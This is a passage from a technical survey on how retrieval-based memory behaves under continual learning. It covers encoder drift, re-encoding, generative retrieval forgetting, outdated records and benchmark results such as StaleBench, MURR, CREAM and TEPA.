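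Panini has a similar risk because its predictor receives only the question-answer pairs. Rajesh and colleagues traced some of its errors to events that the language model left out when it processed a document, and others to pairs that it wrote in only one direction. HippoRAG 2 can also miss statements when it builds its graph, but it searches the original passages as well, so a fact missing from the graph is harder to find but not lost.

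Keeping the originals next to their summaries prevents the loss but adds entries that compete in the search. In the comparison by Rajesh and colleagues, RAPTOR, a system that stores summaries at several levels, averaged 45.2, which was 5 points below dense retrieval. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute its lower scores on factual questions to noise from the generated summaries.

*MegaMem* instead uses summaries as a second way to reach the original text. It searches a detailed index and a summarised one, and follows each match in the summaries back to its source, so the predictor still gets the original wording. If the detailed index finds the evidence for 80% of questions, and the summaries lead to it for half of the rest, the two together find it for 90%.

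Summaries also complicate one of the main advantages of an external store, which is that an operator can correct or delete a single record. Deleting a conversation doesn't remove its content from existing summaries, and correcting a record leaves the old error in any summary already written from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends keeping links from each summary to its sources, so that when a record changes, the operator can find the summaries that need checking.

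## What happens to old records when the encoder is retrained?

Freezing an encoder stops it from forgetting but also from learning. Yang, Tonellotto and colleagues (2025), in *MURR*, point out that someone who searched for "Harris" in 2024 probably wanted a different Harris from someone who searched in 2014. An encoder trained only once keeps encoding words in their old sense. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, call this silent degradation. The search still returns a full page of results, so users may not notice that the results have got worse.

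Operators therefore have a reason to retrain the encoder on recent data. But the encoder is also a neural network with shared weights, so it can forget just as the predictor can.

### Two ways to lose a record that is still in the store

The first is ordinary catastrophic forgetting in the retriever, where the new encoder ranks records on old topics less accurately than the old one did. Even if it re-encodes the question and every record, it may place a question on an old topic closer to the wrong record than to the right one.

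The second is key drift, a mismatch between keys made by an older encoder and queries made by a newer one. It can ruin retrieval even when the new encoder has forgotten nothing. Suppose the right record has the key (1, 0), a wrong record has the key (0, 1), and the encoder turns the question into the query (1, 0). Each record's score is the dot product of its key and the query. Retraining then rotates the encoder's outputs by 60 degrees, so the same question becomes (0.5, 0.87).

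| | Score of the right record | Score of the wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Old query, old keys | 1 | 0 |
| New query, old keys | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| New query, new keys | 1 | 0 |

With the old keys, the wrong record now ranks first. Re-encoding both records rotates their keys by the same 60 degrees and restores the order. A rotation of less than 45 degrees would have kept the right record first.

In *RELAY*, Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026) measured the mismatch between new queries and old keys in systems that find the image belonging to a caption. They replaced the encoder with one from a different family in one test and with a larger model in another. When they searched the old keys with the new queries, the correct image came first for 0.06% and 0.03% of captions, no better than chance, whereas the old systems had scored 50% and 61%. In a third test, the new encoder was a further-trained version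 of the old one and scored 67% on the old keys, above the old encoder's 61%. Old keys can evidently stay usable after moderate retraining, but not after a switch to another model.

Each of the main remedies has a price:

| Remedy | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Keep the encoder frozen | Adapting to new topics and new uses of words |
| Encode every record again | Computing time that grows with the store |
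| Train the new encoder to fit the old keys | Some freedom to learn the new material |
| Correct new queries for the measured drift | Accuracy, because the correction is only an estimate |
| Replay or distillation for the encoder | Some plasticity, with no guarantee that old keys still match |

### Encoding everything again

At 1,000 passages a second, encoding 22 million passages takes about six hours, and encoding a billion takes more than eleven days. Re-encoding the whole store repeats this work after every update. If a store gains one batch of records a month and the operator retrains the encoder monthly, re-encoding everything each time means encoding 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 batches in the first year, compared with 12 if each record is encoded only once.

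Re-encoding also requires the original records. In *Learning Continual Compatible Representation for Re-indexing Free Lifelong Person Re-identification*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2024) study systems that recognise a person across camera images, where privacy rules may allow only the vectors to be kept. *CL2R* (2022) treats this as an argument for compatible encoders, since a service that never has to re-encode its images may not need to keep them.

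While the records are being re-encoded, the index holds a mixture of old and new keys. In the example, a third record that is loosely related to the question might have the old key (0.6, −0.8). The old query would give it a score of 0.6, well below the right record's 1. If the system has re-encoded this record but not the right one, the new query gives the loosely related record 0.6 and the right record 0.5, so the loosely related record ranks higher.

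Wang and colleagues found a severe drop in retrieval accuracy when an index contained both old and new keys. With one method, the correct image came first for 61% of captions before re-encoding began, 14% when a tenth of the images had new keys, and 72% at the end. New keys tended to get higher scores than old ones, so images with new keys outranked the correct ones. Rescaling the scores of old and new keys separately, to make them comparable, brought the 14% back to 61% without changing any vectors. An operator can also avoid mixing keys by running the old encoder and index until the new index is complete, but this requires storing both indexes.

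### What fresh keys cannot repair

Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, tested whether encoding every document again restores the old accuracy, as it would if key drift were the whole problem. They trained a text encoder with 137 million parameters on five datasets in turn, covering web search, two kinds of question answering, fact checking and finance, with about 22 million documents in all. They measured accuracy with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

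| Method | Web searches (first dataset) | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining, old keys | 34.8 | 49.4 |
| Plain retraining, all documents encoded again | 33.8 | 50.1 |
| Plain retraining, queries corrected | 38.4 | 53.5 |
| Retraining with distillation, queries corrected | 39.3 | 54.1 |
| Training on all five datasets together | 39.2 | 54.1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 22.8 | 43.0 |

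The encoder scored 40.2 on web searches immediately after training on them. Recomputing the keys with the retrained encoder eliminated the mismatch between queries and keys, but the score was still only 33.8, so the encoder must have become worse at web search. The old keys preserved the earlier encoder's better representations of the documents, and adjusting the new queries to match those keys recovered 3.6 of the 5.4 points lost.

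Re-encoding improved results by 4 to 5 points on two other datasets but worsened them by almost 5 on a third. Goswami and colleagues suggest that retraining moves the vectors of long texts further than those of short ones, and that this leaves documents badly aligned with their questions. On the web-search data, the vectors of even the shortest documents had moved further on average than those of the longest queries.

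To correct for drift, the system passes the new dataset's training queries through both the old and the new encoder after each round of training, then averages the differences into a single drift vector. When a question concerns an older dataset, the system subtracts the drift vectors of all later updates from the question's embedding and searches the old keys.

In the rotation example, the query moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87), a drift of (−0.5, 0.87), and subtracting that drift gives (1, 0) again. But a rotation moves different queries in different directions. If the training queries were spread evenly around the circle, their drifts would average to zero, and subtracting the average would correct nothing. The method can undo only the movement that queries share. This shared movement seems to have been large here, because using 20 drift vectors for different regions added at most 0.7 points.

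The main weakness is that the system needs the dataset each question belongs to in order to choose the right correction and index. The test questions were labeled with their dataset, but a user's question about an old topic doesn't come with that label.

Distillation, the other method in the table, penalises the new encoder for changing the vectors it produces for the new training data. On its own, it raised the average score only from 49.4 to 50.8 and lowered the fact-checking score by 4.5 points. It reduces drift but doesn't remove it, so the two methods work best together.

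### Training a new encoder to fit the old keys

RELAY, the method from Wang and colleagues, instead makes compatibility part of the training. It uses separate encoders for queries and documents. It first trains a new query encoder against the old keys, which stay fixed, then freezes that encoder and trains a new document encoder to match it. The same query therefore works on records with old keys and records with new ones. Before any re-encoding, the new query encoder alone raised accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points over the old system. After a complete upgrade, accuracy was within one point of a pair of encoders trained together without regard to compatibility. But each test involved a single upgrade on unchanging captions and images, so it measured key drift and not the forgetting of old topics.

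MURR is designed for a longer stream, with no re-encoding at all. After each period, or session, it keeps 200 training examples together with the document vectors that the encoder produced at the time. In the next session, the encoder trains on new and stored examples, and a second term in the loss keeps its vectors near the stored ones:

L = (ranking loss on new and stored examples) + α · (average distance between the new and stored vectors of old documents).

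In the rotation example, the right record's new key would be a distance of 1 from its old key, so this term would work against the rotation. Each session has its own index. The system searches all of them with the newest encoder's query and merges the results by score.

Yang and colleagues tested MURR on questions and answers from internet forums about science, recreation, technology, lifestyle and writing, arranged into four artificial streams of five sessions each. They measured how often a relevant document appeared in the top five results. MURR did significantly better than every alternative in all sessions after the first. The worst strategy was to start again from the same pretrained language model in each session and train only on the newest topic. Even never updating the encoder worked better. Still, this strategy was usually within 20 percentage points of the best method, which was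 closer than the team expected. The shared starting model may be the reason, as in the third of the RELAY tests.

MURR gave worse results when it kept stored examples but dropped the distance term, and when it had no stored examples. The exact number of examples made little difference. Five sessions are too few to show whether small movements accumulate over years.

MURR also requires labels showing which documents answer the new questions. *L2R* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2023) handles new documents that arrive without such labels. Its encoder trains by moving a query towards relevant documents and away from irrelevant ones, some of which come from a memory of earlier material. The encoder learns most from irrelevant documents that look relevant, but without labels, some of these may be relevant after all. L2R therefore rates candidates by how likely they are to be irrelevant, and also favours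 variety. It keeps its new vectors compatible with the stored keys, so the old documents don't need encoding again. It still relies on a fixed set of queries with known answers, which may not cover topics that appear later.

### CREAM: updating an encoder without labels

*CREAM* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains without labels. It sorts incoming queries and documents into clusters by topic, starts a new cluster when an item fits none of them, and, at the end of each session, drops items far from their cluster's centre. To make training examples, it picks varied queries from all the clusters. For each query, it treats the most similar document as the right answer and the least similar documents in nearby clusters as wrong ones.

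CREAM also uses a form of multi-vector search that adds up the similarity of each query word to its best match in the document.

Son and colleagues simulated ten sessions from each of two five-domain collections, LoTTE (the forum data used for MURR) and MS MARCO (web searches). Each session's training queries came from two domains, one carried over and one new. Its test queries also included a domain that had just dropped out. A LoTTE session had about 500,000 documents. The table shows how often a relevant document appeared in the top five, averaged over the ten sessions.

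| Method | LoTTE (%) | MS MARCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Without labels* | | |
| CREAM | 48.6 | 73.7 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| Random replay | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| L2R | 21.0 | 36.8 |
| *With labels* | | |
| Random replay | 45.9 | 76.3 |
| L2R | 32.8 | 63.0 |

Without labels, CREAM performed about as well as random replay did with labels. A version of CREAM that never updated its encoder scored 46.1% on LoTTE and 65.4% on MS MARCO, so updating the encoder added only 2.5 points on LoTTE and 8.3 on MS MARCO. Most of CREAM's lead over keyword search on LoTTE therefore came from comparing texts word by word.

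Updating the encoder without the clusters was worse than not updating it, scoring 38.1% compared with 62.8%. An encoder trained on answers it selected itself can reinforce its mistakes, and the clusters seem to limit this.

These results don't show whether CREAM protects old records. Each test searched only the current session's documents, using the current encoder, so no new query had to match an old key. Results on the domain that had just dropped out give a little evidence about forgetting in the encoder, but the reported averages combine them with results on the other two domains.

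### When the index is in the weights

Generative retrieval doesn't use keys. Instead, a model takes the question as input and generates the identifier of a relevant document one token at a time, restricted to a list of valid identifiers. The documents can stay intact on disk, but the link from question to document exists only in the model's weights. Adding a document requires training the model, which can erase the links to other documents.

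CLEVER, introduced in *Continual Learning for Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), protects old documents' identifiers first. It cuts a document's vector into 24 pieces and replaces each with the number of the closest entry in a list of 256 typical pieces. These 24 numbers form the document's identifier. When a new document contains a piece unlike anything on the list, CLEVER adds an entry. When the piece is moderately different, CLEVER adjusts the closest entry slightly but keeps its number. Old documents keep their identifiers in both cases.

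While learning new documents, CLEVER also replays old ones with similar identifiers and trains on artificial questions about both, and its training penalizes changes to weights that mattered before. Chen and colleagues started with 60% of the MS MARCO documents and added the rest in four batches. They scored each model by averaging 1/rank for the first relevant document, counting anything beyond tenth place as zero, and multiplying by 100. CLEVER's score fell from 45.0 to 43.8, while that of a model that simply trained on each new batch fell from 42.8 to 34.9. *From Matching to Generation* (2024), a survey, describes DSI++ as replaying generated questions about existing documents. The score for DSI++ fell from 42.5 to 38.3.

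Replaying the same number of random old documents instead of similar ones lowered CLEVER's final score to 38.6, below the 40.3 it reached without replaying any. Recomputing the list of typical pieces for every batch, which gives old documents new identifiers, also lowered the final score, to 37.9.

In *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026) tested whether such losses come from training or just from having more documents to choose between. They froze a model that had learned half of a collection and doubled the list of identifiers it could produce. The share of old questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell by at most 3 percentage points. Training on the new documents caused far larger losses, but it was necessary because the frozen model found a relevant new document for only 6% to 20% of questions.

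Their remedy has two stages. They first train the model on the new documents in the usual way. They then freeze it and adjust only an attached memory, a table of vectors that the model reads while generating an identifier. At each step, the model's internal state selects a few rows, and their weighted sum changes the scores of the possible next tokens. The second stage updates 10,000 rows, favouring those used often for the new questions and rarely for earlier ones. The 10% of rows used most in the past never change. Neither stage trains on old questions.

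The table gives results on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, after five added batches. Each identifier here consists of a page's title and web address. The scores use the same rank-based measure as those for CLEVER.

| System | New documents, just after their batch | All documents, at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.6 | 31.6 | −25.9 |
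| Ordinary training, then memory head | 52.9 | 42.3 | −9.2 |
| CLEVER | 32.5 | 14.7 | −24.2 |
| Dense retrieval (DPR) | 40.8 | 38.0 | −4.2 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 47.6 | 44.9 | −4.5 |

The memory head removed well over half of the forgetting and lowered the score on new documents by less than 3 points. It made old documents retrievable again without training on old questions, so the first stage had probably hidden many of the links more than destroyed them, as in spurious forgetting.

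The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the published averages are inconsistent. Both versions start from the same model, so they should have the same score on the first batch, but their averages imply 41 for one and 35 for the other. On MS MARCO, the memory head's averages imply a negative score, which is impossible. The direction of the effect was the same in every setting that Mekonnen and colleagues tried.

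CLEVER's results also differ greatly between the two papers. On MS MARCO, Chen and colleagues report an average loss of under 1 point on earlier batches, while Mekonnen and colleagues report a loss of 26 points. The later test used about a tenth as many documents and different batches, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. How well CLEVER prevents forgetting may depend heavily on the details of training.

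The two systems with an external index lost only 4 to 5 points. DPR kept its document encoder frozen and retrained only its query encoder, so its keys never changed. BM25 has no trained weights, so its loss must come from the growing collection, as new documents crowd out old ones in the results and change the word counts.

### When keyword search is the safer choice

BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length. When new documents arrive, the system updates its word counts. BM25 has no trained encoder, so retraining can't cause key drift or make the system forget how to rank old topics.

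BM25 has its biggest advantage on new topics without labelled examples. In the CREAM experiments, it beat every other label-free method except CREAM on both collections. It also does well when questions and documents share distinctive names. In the test by Goswami and colleagues, its best result was 75.3 on fact checking, slightly above the 75.1 of an encoder trained on all five datasets together.

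Retraining the encoder does not affect BM25, but in the same test BM25 scored only 22.8 on web searches, while the retrained encoder scored 34.8 even with mismatched keys and no correction. An encoder that has forgotten something can still be much better than a method that was not trained to recognise paraphrases.

A frozen encoder may still be less stable than keyword search. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the score of a frozen DPR fell from 38.5 to 23.7 as the MS MARCO collection grew, while BM25's score stayed at about 29. The result is puzzling. The added documents were a random sample of the same collection, so new topics can't explain the fall, and they increased the collection's size by only two-thirds, so crowding should have been mild.

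Keyword search is therefore the safer choice when labels are scarce, when questions contain exact names or codes, or when an operator has to change encoders often and can't re-encode the store each time. For text, a system can also keep a keyword index alongside the vectors, so a record whose vector no longer matches the query may still be found by its words.

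## What happens when the right answer changes?

A system can keep every record, find any of them on request, and still answer wrongly because the world has changed. Under concept drift, a store that preserves everything also preserves stale entries, which are records that were once right but no longer are. These entries match a question as well as they did when they were true.

### Five old records and one new one

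Suppose Reyes was the mayor of a town until 2025, when Osei took office. A retrieval store holds five news reports that name Reyes as mayor and one that names Osei. In 2026, someone asks, "Who is the mayor?"

| Year of report | Mayor named | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Reyes | 0.80 |
| 2021 | Reyes | 0.84 |
| 2022 | Reyes | 0.79 |
| 2023 | Reyes | 0.82 |
| 2024 | Reyes | 0.81 |
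| 2026 | Osei | 0.78 |

A system that retrieves the three most similar reports gets those from 2021, 2023 and 2024. All of them name Reyes, so nothing in the prompt hints at a change. The question mentions only the office, and so do all six reports, so the small differences in similarity come from wording and have nothing to do with which name is current. If the order is effectively random, the new report misses the top three half the time. With m old reports, one new one and k retrieved, the chance of missing it is

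1 − k/(m + 1),

which reaches 90% with 29 old reports and three retrieved.

A better encoder doesn't help here, because the old reports are about the right subject. In the earlier crowding example, the distractors were about other things, so a better encoder could rank them lower. Retrieving all six reports would include the new one, but also the five old ones.

Deleting the five old reports would fix this answer. But the store would then have no evidence for "Who was the mayor in 2022?", and the system might answer Osei. Tests therefore need to allow for questions about both the past and the present. The scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to invalidate outdated memories, accept an outdated memory as evidence about the past and count it as an error only if the answer presents it as current.

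### Remedies and the errors they introduce

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compares several remedies on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and heads of government. The store receives one short statement for each successive value of a fact, and each question asks for the current value. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

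The simplest remedy is to retrieve a few candidates by similarity and put the newest first. With two candidates, the current answer then ranked first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. This works only if the new record is among the candidates. In the mayor example, the newest of the top three is the 2024 report, which still names Reyes. In StaleBench, this kind of reranking succeeded for 97% of the facts with two versions but only 53% of those with three or more.

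Recency weighting gives every record a bonus that shrinks with age:

score = similarity + λ · d^age.

With λ = 0.2 and d = 0.5 per year, Osei's report scores 0.78 + 0.20 = 0.98, and the best of the Reyes reports scores 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. But the bonus also puts old facts that are still true at a disadvantage. A ten-year-old record of the town's founding date, with a similarity of 0.90, gets almost no bonus and would rank below a new, loosely related report that scores 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95. RAM-OL's time gate is an extreme form of recency weighting that excludes everything past a set age. Recency weighting reached 78% on StaleBench, but that benchmark tests only facts that changed, so it does not measure the harm to retrieving facts that stayed the same.

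Another option is to keep one record per fact and overwrite it when a new version arrives. This requires the system to recognise when two statements concern the same fact. Matching names against a list worked for 97% of questions when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 17%, because the system filed most of them as new facts. Matching by vector similarity fell from 86% to 51%. Among the methods without a list of aliases, approximate name matching did best with short forms, at 83%, when applied to both the question and the stored statements.

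If the system matches a new fact to the wrong record, it permanently overwrites that record. Murshed also tested a version of ERASE, a method in which a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored facts nearest to each new statement. With a larger model, this version of ERASE ranked the current answer first for 95% of questions. With a smaller model, it sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and the search returned no version of the fact for 13% of questions.

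Retiring a record is safer than overwriting it. The system keeps the old record but gives it a validity interval, so Reyes is mayor until 2025 and Osei from 2025 onwards. A time-aware query searches only the records valid on the date in question, so the system can answer both the question about now and the one about 2022. In StaleBench, marking old statements as invalid was as accurate as overwriting them when the matching was good, though the store was about twice as large. The search also has to use the marks. Graphiti, a memory system that works this way, marked 157 of 179 superseded statements as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current answer first for only 35% of questions. When the search put valid statements first, the figure was 83%.

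Intervals depend on when a fact became true, but a timestamp usually gives the date of writing, which may be much later. A 2026 article about a bridge that "Mayor Reyes" opened in 2021 could look like new evidence that Reyes is in office. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, the accuracy of reranking by date fell from 93% to 48%, about the level of plain search. Overwriting ignores timestamps, so its accuracy did not change, but it relies on facts arriving in order. Shuffling the order of arrival lowered its accuracy from 97% to 47%, and it fell to 88% even when only a tenth of the facts had an old report arriving late.

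The system can also misjudge which date a question refers to. "Who is the mayor?" usually refers to the present, but to answer "Who was the mayor when the bridge opened?" the system must first search for the opening date.

### Choosing between two versions in the prompt

The predictor may not use the current record even when retrieval ranks it first. Murshed gave the top five results from each method to a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, and scored its answers with and without each statement's year in the prompt.

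| Method | Current answer ranked first (%) | Correct answers, no dates (%) | Correct answers, dates shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 55.8 | 95.9 |
| Similarity search, newer of top two first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 95.7 |
| Name matching, all versions kept, newest first | 98.9 | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| Name matching, only the latest version kept | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The last two methods return the same first result for every question and differ only in the results below it. Outdated statements in those lower results still reduced the model's score by 66 points when it had no dates. A second model, GLM-4.6, lost 30 points.

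Reranking by date lowered Qwen's score by 23 points compared with plain search. Reversing the order of the retrieved statements turned that loss into a 14-point gain, so the model probably tended to answer from whichever statement came last. Showing the model the dates almost removed the problem, and it takes much less work than reorganising the store.

However, a model can still give an outdated answer when it is told which statements are newer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*) used a benchmark of numbered statements, some of which replace earlier ones, and told the model that higher numbers are newer. For 74 questions, they compared two prompts of four statements each. One contained the newest statement on the subject and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version. This substitution lowered accuracy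 from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

In a separate test with the smaller model, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the text always included the newest statement.

### Lasting updates and passing exceptions

So far the newest statement has always been the right one, but people also mention temporary exceptions. A traveller who prefers trains may need to fly once, and the next trip should still be by train. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used 50 travel-planning scenarios to test plasticity and stability separately. They define plasticity as adopting a valid, lasting update, and stability as keeping an established preference when the newer evidence is temporary.

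They added eight memories to each scenario without changing the question, the memory needed to answer it or the right answer. The system retrieved three memories at a time. Before the additions, plasticity was 84% and stability 92%. The table shows how plasticity changed.

| Eight added memories | Keyword search (points) | Dense retrieval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −2 | −18 |
| Repeated history | −34 | −46 |
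| Conflicting values for the same preference | −50 | −44 |

The kind of memory mattered more than the number of memories. In a separate test, increasing a scenario's memories from 3 to 135 lowered average plasticity only from 51% to 45.5%. The heavy losses resemble the mayor example. With conflicting values, keyword search retrieved the needed memory in only 34% of cases, but the predictor answered correctly in all of them. Dense retrieval found the memory in 54% of cases, and the predictor answered correctly in 74% of those, so errors occurred in both retrieval and prediction.

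The system resisted valid updates, but it was no better at resisting temporary ones. Repeated history left stability unchanged with both search methods, and conflicting values lowered it from 92% to 54% with dense retrieval.

The researchers also planted false memories. The system accepted at most 2% of those presented as recent. When they were described as lasting updates, it accepted 23% with keyword search and 12% with dense retrieval. When they were worded as authoritative corrections, it accepted 26% and 14%. A system that learns to follow corrections therefore also needs to check their source.

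### Remembering the old answer as well as the new one

In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) borrowed the design of the word-pair experiments described at the start. Psychologists call this design A-B, A-C, because people first learn to associate A with B and then A with C. In Ding and Wu's version, a memory system receives a fact, a legitimate update and a later distractor. It then has to give the current value, the previous one and sometimes the source of the change. Other episodes test unreliable sources, facts repeated many times in the conversation, and facts mentioned again just before new evidence arrives. They ran the suite of 56 short episodes on six memory systems.

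Graphiti and another system, LangMem, had similar overall accuracy, at 62.5% and 65.2%. Graphiti was better at giving previous values, with 96% correct against LangMem's 68%, but worse at giving current ones, with 66% against 80%. The statistical evidence is strong for the gap on previous values. The gap on current values is smaller and less certain, but it fits the StaleBench result, where Graphiti kept old statements and its default search returned them as if they were current.

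A system can be good at both updating values and keeping old ones. A-MEM, which stores memories as linked notes, scored 91% in episodes that required an update and 86% in those that required keeping the old value. Its overall accuracy of 88.4% was almost the same as that of a model given the whole history.

Adding time labels to ordinary retrieval raised overall accuracy only from 68.3% to 68.8%. In a small group of episodes, the new value and the reason for the change were in different conversations. Ordinary retrieval gave the current value in 8% of these episodes, with or without labels. When the researchers supplied the relevant conversations, the figure was 92%. Time labels can help the predictor choose between versions, but only if the search has found the right records.

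### Changes that nobody announces

Often no new record states that the old one is wrong. A user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take it into account. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same attribute as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the others, as with the broken leg, a change in one attribute affects another.

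For each scenario, one question asks directly whether the old belief still holds, another assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and a third is an ordinary request that depends on the change. The best model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 55.2%. When the change concerned the same attribute, it correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of those that assumed the old belief. For knock-on changes, the figures were 69% and 14%. Newer models may well do better, but the gap shows that a model can identify a change when asked about it and still accept a user's outdated assumption.

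Failure to retrieve the new remark explains only part of this. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered 56% of those incorrectly. Earlier, when a new remark arrived, its search found the old memory in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, a prototype that determines what each new remark invalidates when it stores the remark. It searches both the attribute that changed and others that the change may affect, then labels old memories as current, stale or unresolved. With GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the history directly. It gained most on the direct questions and on those that assumed the old belief. On ordinary requests it scored only 32% to 43%, below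 Gemini's 55% to 71%.

Some of the required inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user living in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the system is supposed to conclude that they have moved, though they might be on holiday. A system should also be able to restore a memory it has retired. If a user breaks a leg, for example, a memory about cycling may be retired, but it becomes useful again once the leg heals.

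### When old memories are worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stale entries can make a system worse than one with no memory. In each of 50 sequences of 160 tasks, a simulated agent chose tools while a hidden condition determined which tool worked. The condition was stable at first, then drifted slightly, reversed completely and returned to its original state. During the full reversal, an agent that only added memories succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, one with no memory on 30.9%, and one using TEPA on 95.0%. A version with real file operations gave nearly the same results (20.3%, 29.8% and 95.0%).

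TEPA gives each record a key for its subject and a value for what it claims about that subject. It counts the later observations that support the record, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates the chance that it is still valid as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

It retires a record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with 20 supporting observations would need 49 contradictions to reach that point, so a second rule uses only recent results. Once there are at least three, it retires the record if fewer than 34% of them support it. Retired records go into an archive and can become active again, which suits recurring regimes.

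Keeping the latest value scored 21.0%, no better than adding memories. That method stored only successes, so it kept the old tool until another one happened to work. It does much better when new facts arrive as plain statements. On the numbered-statement benchmark that Poikarayil and colleagues used, with a language model giving the answers, keeping the latest value and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while adding memories without retiring any scored 58.3%. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required several facts in sequence.

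The reversal tests used fixed programs in place of a language model. This isolates the effect of the memory rules, but a language model might stop using a retrieved memory that keeps failing, so the harm may differ in size when one is used. In a third simulation, where a user's preferences reversed, the agent that only added memories scored 13.8% and the agent without memory scored 83.7%. A version of TEPA that also tests new memories before using them scored 87.2%. Most of its advantage over the agent that only added memories came from avoiding harm, since the agent without memory scored almost as well.

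### When the retrieved text disagrees with the weights

An outdated answer can also come from the predictor's weights. In the experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues, many of the "new" facts were invented and contradicted real ones. One statement, for example, said Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. With no competing statement in the prompt, both models followed the text over their weights, as instructed, and gave the invented answer to every question. When the prompt also contained the outdated statement, which named the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais, they often chose that instead. The weights may have influenced this choice, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the contradiction itself. Repeating it with unfamiliar names would help.

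StaleBench provides a rough comparison. Without the store, its two models could give the current answer to only 9% and 24% of the questions. When shown the dates, they resolved almost all the conflicts. This would be expected if conflicts are easier to resolve when the weights hold little information about the answer, although the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

The DynamicQA benchmark found that changeable facts are harder to override with text than permanent ones, while the MuLan benchmark found that they are easier. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results and then ran each test on the other's data. MuLan's test puts an altered fact in the prompt and checks whether the model repeats it. On MuLan's own data, Llama 2 Chat repeated the altered version for 52% of changeable facts and 39% of permanent ones. On DynamicQA's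 data, the order reversed, with 27% for changeable facts and 44% for permanent ones.

The definitions explain some of the disagreement. DynamicQA identified changeable facts by how often Wikipedia editors had altered them, but more than half of those facts had only one more edit than the permanent ones, and some of the edits may have been corrections. Results also varied with model size. Of three Gemma 3 models, only the middle one, with 4 billion parameters, accepted changes to changeable facts more readily. There seems to be no general rule yet, at least for models with up to 12 billion parameters.

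A model's weights can also hold both the old and new answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies questions on which a model favours the old answer but gives the new one a reasonable probability when the question includes a time cue. The paper suggests that models may favour older facts because those facts appeared more often in training, but it tests this only indirectly. If that is right, adding a date to the question may help even when the retrieval store contains nothing relevant.

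Researchers have studied this problem with timestamped news since at least StreamingQA (2022), a benchmark for how question-answering models adapt to new knowledge over time through retrieval or new training. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) introduced two benchmarks, Temporal Wiki and Unified Clark, in which knowledge accumulates and changes. StaleBench, the most recent, keeps the weights fixed and tests only the store and how the predictor uses it. Comparing updates to the store with updates to the weights requires supplying the same changed facts in both the prompt and the training data. One test did this with changes to Wikipedia, and its results are relevant to deciding when to update the weights.

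## Can retrieval preserve skills as well as facts?

In the two-weight example, the store holds one record for each task. It returns the right answer, 2, for the old input (1, 1). For the new input (0, 3), it copies the same record and returns 2, but the rule that fits both tasks gives 6.

A fact here is an answer that a system can reuse unchanged, while a skill is a procedure that gives right answers to new inputs. The two records contain enough information to recover the skill. If the system retrieves both and trains on them briefly, the damaged weights move from (0, 1) to (0, 2), and the output for (0, 3) is 6. If it retrieves only the nearest record, local adaptation moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5), and the output is 4.5. A store of examples can therefore preserve a skill, but only if the system retrieves enough of them and relearns the rule from them.

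Nearest-neighbour language models mix stored next words into the model's prediction. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng et al., 2024) found that they did well on tasks that depend on recall but, even with perfect retrieval, did poorly on tasks that require combining several pieces of information.

### Storing the procedure itself

A store can also hold procedures. Applying the record "double the second number" gives 6 for (0, 3) and the right answer for any other input the rule covers. Current agents (language models that act through tools) store procedures as programs, worked examples and written lessons.

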